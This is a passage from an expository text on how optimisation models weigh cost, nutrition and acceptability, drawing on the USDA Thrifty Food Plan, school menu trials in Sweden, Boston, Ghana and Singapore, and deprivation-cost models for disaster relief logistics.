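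The constraints put the milk in the plan, so changing the objective function made little difference to it. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan*, found the same pattern across the whole 2021 plan. Using data that replicated USDA's, they solved for the diet closest to the average among Americans who eat healthily. The resulting diet included only 29 of 97 food categories, and the cost limit and food-group rules affected the result more than the objective function did.

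They ranked the constraints by Lagrangian semi-elasticity, which resembles a shadow price but measures the change in distance from current diets, rather than the change in cost, when a constraint moves by one per cent. The cost limit ranked first, followed by energy, vitamin E and then some food-group rules, such as the one for dairy. Relaxing the dairy rule would allow a lower cost limit, while a plan closer to what people eat now would need a higher one.

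### When the cheapest diet leaves no choice

The way USDA set the cost limit in 2021 helps explain why the objective function had so little influence. For *An Analysis of the Affordability of Harvard, Mediterranean and DASH Eating Patterns* (2025), Knudsen, Babb and colleagues obtained the agency's code through a freedom of information request and rebuilt the model in Excel. They describe a search that first finds a diet meeting all the other rules with no cost limit. The search then adds a limit and raises it one cent at a time until a diet can meet every rule. That final limit sets the maximum benefit for the age and sex group.

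But at the lowest cost that satisfies every rule, there is usually only one diet to choose. Take the school lunch of porridge and stew, where the cheapest plan was one portion of each, for 55 cents. Suppose the children are used to two portions of porridge and no stew, and the planner wants to stay as close to that as possible:

| Cost limit | Closest lunch allowed | Squared distance from two porridges |
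|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 1 porridge, 1 stew | 2.0 |
| 58 cents | 2.2 porridge, 0.4 stew | 0.2 |

At 55 cents, only one lunch meets the rules, so the children's habits make no difference. Raising the budget by three cents removes nine-tenths of the distance from those habits. A planner who sets the budget at the lowest feasible cost is solving Stigler's problem again with more rules, even though the objective function still refers to habit.

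Habit also affects the 2021 plan through its constraints. USDA added 31 "practicality" rules to bring the diet closer to normal eating. For example, they limit cheap proteins such as eggs, beans and lentils, and stop the plan from supplying all its fruit as juice. Knudsen and colleagues found that the limits on protein foods depend on how much people eat now. For some vegetables, the upper limit is only 5 per cent above the recommended minimum, because few Americans reach even the minimum. The salt limit is also based on current consumption, so a man aged 20 to 50 can have up to 4,188 mg of sodium a day, against the recommended 2,300. These rules keep the plan familiar, but the salt rule does so by allowing a habit that nutritionists want people to give up.

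Parke Wilde and Hayley Fryling of Tufts University have built a spreadsheet that lets anyone examine the trade-off between cost and familiarity. The user enters daily calories for 97 food categories, and the spreadsheet shows the diet's cost, nutrients and distance from current eating. In *Updated Interactive Thrifty Food Plan (TFP) Calculator*, they plot the smallest distance possible at each cost for women aged 20 to 50. Each curve slopes down, so a woman with more to spend can meet the same rules with a more familiar diet.

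The chart shows four of these curves. Diets that only have to supply enough energy cost the least, and the cost rises as nutrient requirements, food-group rules and then practicality rules are added. The chart also marks two daily cost limits for these women, $5.44 from 2015 and $6.83 from the 2021 plan. At $6.83 the official diet is still far from what people currently eat, and the curve shows how much closer it could get with a higher limit.

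So far, the practicality rules, which protect taste and custom, have raised the benefit. Without them, USDA could have justified a lower figure by pointing to a diet with more beans and eggs.

The distance is hard to interpret. Wilde and Fryling explain in *User Guide* that it is measured from the diet recorded in surveys, where people under-report what they eat, so the recorded diet supplies less energy than they need. A plan that copied this diet would have a distance of zero but leave everyone short of calories. A planner also cannot tell from a distance of, say, 0.27 how many households would eat the diet. The distance is useful for ranking diets that meet similar rules, but using it to measure acceptance would require data on what people do when offered the food.

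### Why people eat what they eat

Using habit as a proxy for acceptability has advantages. Surveys record what people across the country eat, and USDA can update the figures. Officials don't have to decide which dishes are acceptable, as Foytik did with his palatability requirements. A model that starts from actual diets is also less likely to produce a menu of bran and bouillon.

But people also eat what they can afford, what the nearest shop sells and what they have time to cook. Suppose a mother buys few vegetables because the only shop within walking distance stocks almost none. The survey records a diet low in vegetables, and the model counts every added vegetable as a departure from her preferences, even though she might welcome it. Knudsen and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis, because the framework assumes that everyone has access to the current diet.

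The formula treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike because it measures only the gap between two quantities. For women aged 20 to 50, the 2006 model cut soft drinks from 669 grams a day to one gram and raised fruit other than citrus, melon and berries from 47 grams to 270. Many women would probably resent losing the drinks, and many might be glad of the fruit if they could afford it. Babb and colleagues warn against reading their results as proposals for dietary change, since there are no objective criteria for what change a population would find acceptable.

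According to Knudsen and colleagues, earlier versions of the plan used the eating habits of the poorest part of the population. This risked a circle in which low incomes led to cheap diets, which then helped justify a low benefit. For 2021, USDA switched to the habits of people across the income range who had comparatively healthy diets. This reduces that risk, but it also makes the plan's distance from observed diets a less direct guide to what SNAP households will accept, because a diet close to what higher-income people eat can still be unfamiliar to a family on benefits.

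The model also leaves out the cook's time, which appears in neither the objective function nor the constraints. Home cooking from basic ingredients makes the plan cheaper, but critics have argued for years that its menus demand an unrealistic amount of shopping and preparation. An extra hour a day, valued at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, comes to about $218 a month, roughly a quarter of the $836 that the 2021 plan allowed a family of four. A household with a retired grandparent at home may have the hour to spare, but a single parent with two jobs probably doesn't. Including time would mean either pricing it, which raises the measured cost of each diet, or capping the hours, which pushes the plan towards ready-made food.

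#### A plan for Hispanic households

If the plan uses habit to judge what people will accept, its contents depend on whose habits USDA measures. A 2024 study rebuilt the 2021 plan around the diets of Hispanic Americans, using USDA's prices, nutrient data and method and the same total cost. The resulting food basket had more pork, wholegrain cereal, fruit juice and cheese than the official one, and less poultry. Pork Checkoff, the US pork industry's research and promotion programme, funded the study and hosts its abstract on its research site.

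The funding matters because of how the researchers set up the model. They separated fresh pork from other red meat and also tested a version in which pork replaced both poultry and other red meat. Maillot and Poinsot had earlier used the same method to study the place of fresh pork in the 2021 plan, in work that also appears on an industry site. The finding may still be right, since a group that eats more pork would plausibly get a plan with more pork in it. But a food can stand out in the results only if it has its own category, and researchers with another sponsor might have separated out beans or corn tortillas.

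The study does show that the same budget can support more than one set of customs, at least on paper, but the researchers found no feasible vegetarian version at the same cost for most age and sex groups. Knudsen and colleagues, however, cite earlier research that found vegetarian diets affordable on the maximum benefit. The findings may differ because of the rules in each model, since a nutritionally adequate diet can still break a rule about variety or food groups.

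Knudsen and colleagues also compared the official plan with other eating patterns that health bodies recommend. For adult men, the official pattern requires at least three cups of dairy a day, while their Mediterranean version allows at most one. Women aged 20 to 50 could follow the Mediterranean pattern within the official $6.83, and it was closer to their current diets than the rebuilt official plan (a distance of 0.11 against 0.27). For men of the same age, it was much less familiar and cost $1.42 a day more. These results depend on which rules the researchers had to loosen. The model also prices milk and yoghurt together, which understates the cost of replacing one with the other. Even so, the figures for women suggest that the heavy reliance on milk comes from the official food-group rules and that the budget alone doesn't require it.

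### Who decides what the diet may cost

For most of the plan's history, USDA set the cost first and then designed a diet to fit it. USDA created the Thrifty Food Plan in 1975, after plaintiffs argued in a lawsuit that food stamps (now SNAP) couldn't pay for a healthy diet. Yet the new plan cost the same as the previous one, which USDA had described as a restricted diet for emergency use. The agency re-evaluated the plan in 1983, 1999 and 2006, and each time let the cost rise only with inflation.

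The law didn't require USDA to hold the plan's cost constant. It defined the plan as the diet needed to feed a family of four, "in accordance with the Secretary's calculations". USDA's lawyers told GAO that successive secretaries of agriculture had chosen to keep the cost constant. In 2018 Congress ordered USDA to re-evaluate the plan by 2022 and every five years after that, based on current food prices, food composition, consumption and dietary guidance.

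In 2021 USDA researchers concluded that the old spending limit couldn't buy a diet that met the guidelines, so they raised it until it could. The plan's cost rose by 21 per cent, the first increase beyond inflation in 45 years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the re-evaluation and higher food prices together would add $250 billion to $300 billion to SNAP spending between 2022 and 2031.

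The speed of the work drew criticism. In January 2021 President Biden had told agencies to look for ways to relieve the economic crisis caused by the pandemic. In April senior USDA officials brought publication forward by about six months, cutting the time for data analysis from eight months to about two and a half. The new benefits began on 1 October, just as a temporary pandemic increase ended. The senior Republicans on the agriculture committees in Congress asked GAO to investigate USDA's methods and legal authority, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *USDA updates the thrifty food plan*.

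GAO found that USDA had started revising the Thrifty Food Plan without a project charter, a full management plan or a dedicated project manager. Officials who had worked on the food plan also reviewed it, instead of the formal peer review that USDA had intended. USDA hadn't fully explained its modelling choices or analysed their effects, and GAO expected outsiders to struggle to reproduce the result. In a separate legal decision, GAO concluded that the revised food plan was a rule that USDA should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

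USDA neither accepted nor rejected GAO's eight recommendations, but it disputed some of the standards GAO applied. Officials said that earlier re-evaluations had no charter either and that the legislation effectively served as one. They had met the deadline by hiring staff, working overtime and stopping other projects. The agency has published its data and code, as USDA's *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021* describes. Wilde and Fryling call transparency a key feature of the plan.

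Knudsen and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the model partly supports both sides. Their version selected the same foods as USDA's but in different amounts, partly because the official model interacts with a separate set of food baskets. GAO's findings are about how USDA did and explained the work. They are a good reason to want a better process next time, but they don't show that 21 per cent was too much.

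In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which limits growth in the plan's cost to inflation. Before that, USDA had prepared a study plan for the next re-evaluation, which it expected to publish in 2026. In USDA's 2024 report *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan*, the research firm Mathematica examined three alternatives to the current model and three possible revisions. In January 2026 USDA still listed the 2021 food baskets, updated for inflation, as the basis for benefits. Hurley (2026) reported in *SNAP benefits increase for most on Oct. 1* that an adjustment on 1 October 2026 raised payments for most households.

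The best argument for the limit is that an agency can add hundreds of billions of dollars to spending by revising a model. Many people would leave a decision that large to elected legislators, especially when small changes to the rules can change the answer. There is also some doubt about how much the 2021 increase achieved. Knudsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leung and Wolfson that found no dramatic improvement in participants' food security, diet or mental health. But rising food prices had absorbed much of the extra money, so the study can't show what the increase would have done at stable prices.

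Opponents of the limit argue that it fixes the plan's cost before anyone has worked out what an adequate diet costs. In *SNAP*, a report from the anti-hunger group Food Research & Action Center, Hartline-Grafton and Plata-Nino (2026) contend that restricting benefits is likely to increase food insecurity and worsen health. Knudsen and colleagues report that SNAP households tend to run out of benefits 21 days into the month. This suggests benefits may be too low, but the evidence is limited because most households are expected to add some of their own money. Stronger evidence against the limit is USDA's 2021 finding that the old amount couldn't meet the department's own dietary standards.

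A legislature can reasonably set a budget, but if dietary standards become stricter while the budget stays fixed in real terms, the plan has to move further from what people eat or relax some other rule. In the 2006 model, no diet could meet the recommended sodium limit along with all the other rules for any group that Babb and colleagues studied except women aged 51 to 70, so USDA let the limit rise to what people already consumed. Knudsen and colleagues used the larger 2021 budget and a Harvard eating pattern instead of the official one, and found diets within the recommended sodium limit for all 15 groups, after a tiny change to the starch rule for men aged 20 to 50.

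## School menus tested by what children eat

A school cooks and serves the menu it plans, which allows a more direct test of acceptability than the Thrifty Food Plan does.

Researchers judge how acceptable a school menu is in three ways. They can measure how much it differs from the previous menu by adding up the changes in each ingredient. They can ask children how much they like the food. Or they can measure what children eat, which depends on **uptake**, the share of pupils who take the meal, and **plate waste**, the food pupils take but don't eat.

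Measuring plate waste without uptake is risky. Suppose 90 of a school's 100 pupils take lunch and leave 30 per cent of it, so that together they eat the equivalent of 63 full lunches. If a menu change drives away 40 of them and the other 50 leave only 10 per cent, pupils eat the equivalent of 45. Waste has fallen sharply, mostly because the pupils who disliked the food have stopped taking it.

Likeness is the easiest measure to give a solver because a planner can calculate it before anyone cooks. But it is based on ingredients, while children accept or reject whole dishes. If a cook replaces a tenth of the mince in a pasta sauce with lentils, the ingredient list barely changes, but a child who hates lentils may leave the whole dish uneaten.

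### Three schools near Stockholm

Eustachio Colombo, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainable and acceptable school meals through optimization analysis*, designed a menu to be similar to the usual one and then measured what children ate. In spring 2019, three schools with about 1,600 pupils served their usual menu for four weeks and, after a two-week break, the optimised menu for another four. Swedish school lunches are free, and pupils usually serve themselves.

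The old menu had 40 dishes, which the researchers reduced to a list of 147 foods. If *bi* is the old amount of food *i* and *xi* the new amount, the problem was:

```
minimise     Σ |xi − bi| / bi        (total relative deviation)

subject to   nutrient and energy targets for a school lunch
             greenhouse gases ≤ 60% of the old menu's
             0.25 bi ≤ xi ≤ 2 bi     (for each food)
```

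The last line stopped the solver from cutting any food by more than 75 per cent or more than doubling it, so it could not remove foods or add new ones. The researchers also fixed the amounts of drinking milk and crispbread, which Swedish schools traditionally let pupils take freely.

On paper, emissions fell by 40 per cent, from 829 to 497 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per meal. The cost fell by 11 per cent, from 11.3 to 10.0 kronor, although the objective function didn't include cost. The old menu was 10 per cent short of the iron target and over the limit for saturated fat, but the new list met every requirement. It had 32 per cent less meat and 54 per cent less fruit and berries, with more lentils to replace the iron from red meat.

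Foods changed by 15.2 per cent on average, but an average can hide large changes. If four-fifths of the foods stayed the same and the rest fell by the full 75 per cent, the average would be 15 per cent. The formula also gives doubling the potatoes the same weight as doubling a garnish, and the solver did double the potatoes, the most its limit allowed.

A professional meal planner then turned the list into dishes. She cut the potatoes by 29 per cent, raised the amount of cultured milk and added rye bread and tortillas. The school cooks made further changes where they expected children to reject the food. They used white beans instead of red, left beans out of a few recipes and twice replaced the whole main dish. So the trial tested a solver together with several people who knew what children eat.

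| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions per meal | −42% | −40% | −40% |
| Change in food cost per meal | −7% | −11% | −14% |
| Eaten per pupil, before and after | 245 g, 264 g | 337 g, 324 g | 286 g, 201 g |
| Plate waste per pupil, before and after | 23 g, 24 g | 32 g, 35 g | 39 g, 32 g |
| Pupils rating lunch good or very good, before and after | 37%, 30% | 35%, 30% | 36%, 42% |

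Eustachio Colombo and colleagues found no statistically significant change in eating, plate waste or satisfaction at any school, and concluded that the new menu had no negative effect on consumption or waste. That conclusion looks too strong, because average intake at School 3 fell by 30 per cent.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the daily figures before a change and another to those after it, then tests for a jump or a change in slope. With 20 school days in each period and large swings from dish to dish, the test could easily miss a real drop. School 3 also went from using 313 plates a day to 368, which may explain part of the lower average. But the total amount eaten fell too, from 86 to 73 kg a day.

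School 3's plate waste fell over the same weeks, but the children were taking less of the new food. An official who looked only at the bins would have concluded that they liked it better.

The questionnaire results are not much more reassuring. About 270 pupils answered each time, and the share who rated lunch good or very good fell from 36 to 34 per cent. The questions were about school lunch in general, not that week's, so they could have missed a reaction to the new menu. Nearly two-thirds of pupils did not rate lunch as good even before the change, so designing the new menu to resemble the old one set a low standard.

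The trial had no comparison schools, tested the new menu for only four weeks, and took place in schools whose managers and cooks were already interested in sustainable food. Kitchen staff weighed all the leftovers together, so it is unknown whether the children ate the lentils or picked them out. Leaving the lentils would reduce the children's iron intake, and the body also absorbs iron less well from pulses than from red meat. Still, the trial is evidence that three ordinary kitchens could cook an optimised menu and spend less on ingredients, and that children at two of the schools did not eat much less.

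The researchers attribute the result to the new menu's similarity to the old one, and contrast it with Helsinki, where schools introduced a compulsory vegetarian day each week. Fewer pupils there took lunch, and those who did ate less and left more food on their plates. But the Swedish pupils also still had a choice of two dishes a day, which could matter as much as the ingredients.

### Boston's leftovers and Ghana's twelve cents

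In *Improving school lunch menus with multi-objective optimisation*, Stern, Levine and colleagues (2023) made food eaten part of the objective function. They used leftovers weighed from 7,000 lunches at twelve Boston schools to estimate how much of each dish children eat. The ingredients for a week of lunches cost $6.79 per child, and the children ate $3.92 worth.

They then gave a solver 142 items from the district's menu and seven objectives. Every menu had to meet federal nutrition standards, stay within budget and limit how often a food appeared in a week. When they maximised calories eaten, the solver chose pizza and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and predicted intake rose by up to 692 kcal a week. When they minimised cost, the menu was $2.60 a week cheaper, or about $5 million a year across the district, but children would have eaten fewer calories than they already did. None of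 the ten cheapest main dishes was among the ten that children finished most completely.

Maximising nutritional quality also lowered predicted intake. The resulting menu offered the most fibre of the seven, but children would have eaten more fibre from a menu chosen partly for whether they would finish their food.

Three of the objectives combined nutrition, cost, calories eaten and environmental impact. The solver minimised the sum of each goal's percentage shortfall, with a weight of 1, 10 or 30 on calories eaten. The menu included marinated tofu at a weight of 1 or 10, and at 30 pizza returned alongside the tofu. Depending on the weight, these combined menus raised predicted calorie intake by up to 27 per cent and cut costs by up to 13 per cent.

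No child has eaten these menus, so all the gains are predictions. The model assumes that children will finish the same share of a dish however often it is served, whereas Balintfy's menu models from the 1970s let children's liking for a dish change with how often it appeared. Boston's pupils could also choose between dishes, and the district kept no record of who picked what. If the children who took the tofu were mostly those who like tofu, the leftovers understate how much a whole class would leave uneaten. Vegetarian dishes other than pizza had some of the lowest consumption rates, so Stern and colleagues recommend introducing them slowly, with tastings.

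Researchers from the Swedish trial and colleagues later applied its objective function to Ghana, where the national programme spends about 12 US cents per meal. They weighed ingredients at schools in ten districts and built a typical basket of 45 foods. It fell short of the targets for energy, protein and every vitamin and mineral they checked. They used a solver to search for the most similar basket that met the targets, allowing the amount of each food to fall by up to 80 per cent or rise without limit.

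A budget of 12 cents a meal, after allowing for caterers' running costs and rising prices, made it almost impossible to keep menus similar to the starting recipes. Even when the solver started from recipes that a nutritionist had improved, food quantities changed by an average of 350 per cent. With a 16-cent budget, the average change was 175 per cent. With no budget limit, it was 127 per cent, but meals cost nearly a dollar each. When the solver started from the current recipes, it could meet the nutrient targets only after the researchers dropped the 80 per cent rule, and the resulting basket had no animal foods, fats, oils or grains.

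These results are also only on paper, and the distance from the old menu is harder to interpret than in Sweden because Ghanaian caterers cook what 12 cents will buy. Much of the change came from adding eggs, fish and meat. The formula counts these additions as a departure from local custom, though many children would presumably welcome them. The Thrifty Food Plan has the same weakness when it treats habit as preference. Boston's method avoids this problem by measuring leftovers, but it works only for dishes that the schools already serve.

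SMP PLUS, the World Food Programme's menu planner, lets officials who can't write a linear programme do this kind of calculation. It uses local foods, their prices and nutrient targets to search for affordable menus. The team that modelled Ghana's meals took some of its prices from the planner's database. The saving in Sri Lanka, like those in Boston, covers only menus. The planner could account for what children eat if schools entered both the price of each dish and the share of it that children finish.

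### Singapore's boxed lunches

Children in Singapore traditionally buy lunch from stalls in the school canteen. Stallholders are retiring, and about 60 per cent of schools had trouble filling vacant stalls in 2024, up from 34 per cent in 2020, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education. The ministry's alternative is a central kitchen that cooks boxed meals to order and delivers them. After a pilot at one secondary school, it extended the model to 13 more schools in January 2026.

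The ministry assessed the pilot on operational efficiency, food quality, cost-effectiveness and student satisfaction. None of these required anyone to measure how much children ate. Operators must follow national nutrition guidelines. Under terms the ministry set in 2025, they must also offer at least one full meal for no more than S$2.70 in primary schools and S$3.60 in secondary schools. In optimisation terms, nutrition and price were constraints, but how much children ate was neither a constraint nor part of the objective function.

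The ministry expected less waste, because children order in advance and the kitchen cooks only what they order. By April, members of parliament were asking what share of the food was thrown away. In *Food Wastage and Student Satisfaction Rates in Schools* (2026), the ministry acknowledged waste in the first weeks, especially among younger primary pupils. It said some couldn't finish their portions, and others weren't used to the flavours or to choosing lunch in advance. The ministry gave no waste rate for either the boxed meals or the stalls.

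*AI to Cut School Bento Waste*, a 3L3C blog post promoting AI for school catering, summarises a 3 April report by the broadcaster CNA, whose journalists saw about half of the boxed meals thrown away at several schools. This is the only figure in circulation, and it is second-hand. It comes from a few schools early in the programme and may not be typical. But the ministry's own account leaves little doubt that meals which met the nutrition guidelines were going uneaten.

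Operators have since made some sensible changes, such as replacing celery, which children disliked, with broccoli, which the ministry says they liked better. *Refining Central Kitchen Meal Model an ongoing process* (Ang, 2026) describes adjustments to recipes and portion sizes in response to feedback. Operators offer six to fourteen options a day and track which are most popular. But orders show what children expect to like rather than what they eat, and a child who orders the chicken every day may still leave all the vegetables.

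In May the ministry wrote in *Measuring and Addressing Food Waste Produced with Central Kitchen Meal Model* (2026) that children wasted more fruit and vegetables than other foods, as they do at traditional stalls. Four months after the rollout, it was still establishing baseline measurements. The best time to take them was before the rollout in January, while the same children were still eating from the stalls. Without those earlier figures, the ministry can find out whether waste is falling but will struggle to show whether the central kitchens made it worse.

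The gap goes beyond the central kitchens. Singapore's Health Promotion Board, which sets the nutrition guidelines, collects no data on consumption or plate waste under its healthy school meals programme, according to the Ministry of Health's *Outcome Indicators and Food Consumption Data for Healthy Meals in Schools Programme*. The ministry says it would be hard to attribute outcomes to the programme alone, so the board tracks pupils' eating habits more broadly. This is a fair point about long-term health but a weaker reason not to weigh leftovers, which come from a particular lunch.

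Central kitchens also react slowly. According to 3L3C's summary of the CNA report, changing a recipe takes about ten weeks because the kitchen has to standardise it and get it approved again. A stallholder who hears that the rice is too hard can cook it differently the next day.

### Cooking, queues and tables

The menu models in Sweden, Boston and Ghana set quantities of food or how often a dish appears. Several British schools instead improved their cooking and made dining more pleasant, and uptake rose at the same time, according to *How the quality of school food can be improved to increase uptake* (Hatch and Goudie, 2026), a briefing for the charity the Food Foundation.

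| School or area | Main changes | Uptake before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pokesdown Primary | Fresh local ingredients; pupils lay out the classroom like a restaurant | 28%, 90% |
| Ingol Community Primary | In-house catering; pupils' views on menus; ban on junk food in lunchboxes | 57%, 83% |
| Richmond primary schools | Cooking on site in place of reheated frozen meals; a stricter contract | 26%, 52% |

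The increases are large, but the briefing draws its cases from award schemes and campaign groups, which have little reason to publicise failures. It has no comparison schools, and each school changed several things at once. Ingol's ban also made packed lunches less attractive, which could raise uptake even if nobody liked the hot meals more. The figures cover how many children took lunch and don't include the weight of the food they left. A London secondary school in the same briefing reported higher uptake and less waste, but gave no numbers.

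Still, the cases help explain how a menu can meet its nutritional targets and go uneaten. Richmond's old meals came frozen from Wales, and a solver comparing ingredient lists would score a reheated stew about the same as a fresh one. It also wouldn't account for the queue. One pupil told Hatch and Goudie that children at the front got a full meal, while those at the back got something like chips. Some of his friends had given up on school lunch and ate sweets and biscuits instead. The school planned the same menu for everyone, but what a child got depended on when their class came out.

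The evidence on how to introduce unfamiliar food is mixed. Carryduff Primary School in Northern Ireland replaced a quarter of the meat in two dishes with beans, lentils and other plant protein without telling the children. Staff saw no reaction, and uptake rose from 83 to 86 per cent. At holiday clubs in Birmingham, children were put off by pulses that were cold or labelled vegetarian but liked them hot and well flavoured. But in a Finnish experiment that Eustachio Colombo and colleagues cite, more pupils took a free vegetarian dish only after a campaign had explained the reasons for it. Schools may be able to change a familiar sauce without announcing it, but a dish that looks new probably needs some introduction.

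### Buying meals by auction

Many schools don't cook, and for them the objective is in the catering contract. Chile began awarding its school-meal contracts by combinatorial auction in the late 1990s. In these auctions, caterers can bid for single districts or groups of them, and a solver picks the cheapest set of bids that covers every district.

Suppose a caterer bids to serve two districts of equal size. It asks $1.00 a meal for either district alone but 90 cents a meal if it wins both, because one kitchen could serve them. Its rivals bid 94 cents for the north and 92 cents for the south. Awarding the districts separately would cost an average of 93 cents a meal, so the joint bid wins. An agency that accepted only separate bids would miss this saving, which comes from logistics without requiring any change to the food.

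An agency can treat quality in the auction as a constraint or as a weight. If it sets a minimum standard, the cheapest qualifying bid wins and caterers gain nothing by exceeding the standard. If it uses a weight, it might score quality out of 100 and value each point at 0.2 cents. A meal that scores 80 then beats one that scores 60 if it costs less than 4 cents more. Under both methods, the agency judges what caterers promise, so the winner can still save money by using cheaper ingredients or serving smaller portions unless somebody checks.

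In *Aotearoa's government-funded school lunches failing nutrition standards*, de Seymour, Swinburn and Mackay assessed lunches from a supplier that served 51 per cent of pupils in New Zealand's national programme. The meals provided only about half the energy expected of a school lunch. The supplier had already been in the news for missed deliveries, overheated meals and unsuitable special diets. Richmond, by contrast, saw its price per meal fall by 38p and uptake double after it rewrote its contract in more detail. Higher uptake may have helped lower the price, because a kitchen that serves twice as many children can spread its fixed costs over more meals.

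A buyer could also compare bids by the cost of the food children eat, as 3L3C suggests. If pupils throw away half of a S$3 lunch, each full lunch eaten costs S$6. By the same arithmetic, a $1.05 meal is a better buy than a 90-cent one if children eat 75 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second, because it costs $1.40 per full meal eaten rather than $1.50.

A caterer paid for clean plates would have an incentive to serve foods like pizza, which Boston's solver selected when it was set to maximise only calories eaten. The contract would have to keep the nutrition standards as constraints, and the school, not the caterer, should do the weighing.

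## Putting a price on deprivation or setting a floor

A price is a weight expressed in money, and a floor is a constraint that guarantees everyone at least a minimum. A catering contract that pays for each clean plate but requires meals to meet nutrition standards puts a price on leftovers and a floor under nutrition. Food aid planners also have to choose between a price and a floor when they decide how to account for hunger.

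A price and a floor can produce the same plan, but when costs rise, a floor strains the budget while a price can leave the children with less. In the school lunch of porridge and stew, a floor of 6 mg of iron and a price of 8 cents per missing milligram both lead to one portion of each dish. If stew then goes up from 35 to 38 cents, choosing it over a second porridge costs 18 cents more and avoids only 16 cents of penalty. With the price, the solver therefore replaces the stew with porridge, and each child gets 4 mg of iron. With the floor, it keeps the stew, and the school pays 3 cents more per child.

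### What a floor costs

A common argument for prices is that nobody can avoid them. Every binding floor has a shadow price, so whoever sets the floor has in effect decided that the last unit of protection is worth at least that much. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a World Food Programme (WFP) operation. Supplying all the nutrients people need would cost $10.8 million a month, and supplying 95 per cent would cost $8.8 million. The last five percentage points cost about $400,000 a month each. With the same money, WFP could feed 15 to 20 per cent more people at the 95 per cent standard. A manager who insists on 100 per cent gives up feeding those people, whether or not she knows the figure.

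Prices also reveal inconsistencies between programmes. If one programme pays ten times as much as another for an extra milligram of iron, moving some money from the first to the second would provide more iron overall.

The objection to pricing deprivation is that some goods should not have a price. The Ethics Centre's *Can beggars be choosers* considers aid workers who feed children something the children's culture doesn't regard as food. Drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, it argues that this replaces hunger with another deprivation, the loss of any say over what one eats. On this view, a planner who prices cultural offence at, say, 30 cents in an objective function has misunderstood the problem.

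A shadow price doesn't refute that view. A family that keeps a religious food law may pay $5 a week more for groceries, but it wouldn't necessarily give up the law if the extra cost reached $6. The $5 is what keeping the law costs the family, and the law may be worth far more to them. The argument for prices is right that floors use up money that could have helped someone else, but this doesn't mean officials should be willing to trade away every floor once it becomes expensive enough.

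A floor works well for ruling out food that people won't eat at all, since sending it achieves nothing. It works less well for quantities that a programme may not be able to afford. If the budget is too small to meet every floor, a solver can report only that the problem has no solution.

### Why waiting gets worse with time

Many models of disaster relief come from commercial logistics, where a firm tries to fill its orders at the lowest cost. In *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013) argued that planners should instead minimise social cost, the sum of logistics cost and **deprivation cost**. Deprivation cost is a money value put on going without a necessity, and it rises the longer someone goes without.

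Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, turned this into a working model and explained the problems with the alternatives. Minimising delivery cost makes sense only if the plan must also meet all demand, which is impossible in a shortage. A low fixed penalty for missed deliveries helps little, because the cheapest plan is then to accept the penalty and skip distant places.

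A model that minimises unmet demand doesn't account for urgency, so a thousand people who have waited one day count the same as a thousand who have waited four. This kind of model also adds up missed meals as if they were late orders, although a person who has gone three days without food can't eat three days' worth when the lorry arrives. Equity rules, such as a minimum number of deliveries to each place, may be impossible to meet when supplies are short. Modellers then change the rules until the solver finds a plan, which makes the result arbitrary.

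The social cost objective has three parts:

```
minimise   cost of transport
           + Σ people × g(days waited)    (charged at each delivery)
           + Σ people × g(days waited)    (charged when the plan ends)
```

The function *g* gives the deprivation cost for one person. The last line covers people still waiting when the planning period ends. Without it, a plan could appear to cost less by never reaching them.

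The curve *g* gets steeper with time. Someone who misses a day's food is hungry and uncomfortable, but after several days the body has used up its most accessible reserves and each further day is more dangerous. The increasing steepness gives priority to whoever has waited longest, whereas a straight line would count one person's fifth day without food the same as another person's first.

### Two camps and six lorry loads

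Suppose an agency has one lorry and must deliver one load of food a day for six days. Each load feeds one camp for one day. The two camps, Near and Far, have 100 people each, and everyone ate the day before the plan starts. A trip to Near costs $100 and a trip to Far costs $400. Each person's deprivation cost, in dollars, is the square of the number of days in a row they have gone without food.

| Loads sent to Far | Transport | Deprivation | Social cost |
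|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | $3,600 | $4,200 |
| 1 | $900 | $1,400 | $2,300 |
| 2 | $1,200 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 |

The cheapest delivery plan sends everything to Near. Far goes six days without food, which costs 36 dollars for each of its 100 people. The plan with the lowest social cost sends Far two loads, for example on days 2 and 4. People in Far then go without food on day 1, day 3, and days 5 and 6, which costs 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 dollars each. People in Near miss days 2 and 4, which costs 2 dollars each. Transport costs twice as much as in the cheapest plan, but the deprivation cost falls by more than three-quarters.

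These plans would all score the same under an objective based on unmet demand. Two camps need 12 loads over six days and the agency has six, so every plan in the table leaves six camp-days without food.

A floor could require that nobody go more than one day without food. Only the plan in the bottom row meets this floor, and it costs $1,500. If the transport budget falls to $1,300, the agency has to relax the floor, perhaps to two days, which two loads for Far can satisfy. But those loads could then arrive on days 3 and 6, leaving Far without food for two days twice. This schedule causes more deprivation than delivering on days 2 and 4 but costs the same, so a solver constrained only by the two-day limit could choose either. If deprivation is priced instead, the cut to $1,300 doesn't change the choice of plan, because the best plan costs only $1,200.

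The price fails in a different case, when a place is very expensive to reach. If flooding raised the cost of a trip to Far to $2,400, sending the first load there would cost $2,300 more than sending it to Near and would reduce deprivation cost by only $2,200. The plan with the lowest total cost would then send Far nothing for six days. Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), in *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics*, prove that minimising total deprivation cost with a fixed budget can also lead to arbitrarily unfair plans. They add a penalty for inequality to the objective.

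Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras's model allows a plan to leave a place without supplies for longer than people can survive. It then bars further deliveries there, on the assumption that everyone has died, and relies on the deprivation cost to make such plans unattractive. Where deaths are at stake, a floor that limits waiting time seems safer, with a price to guide decisions above it.

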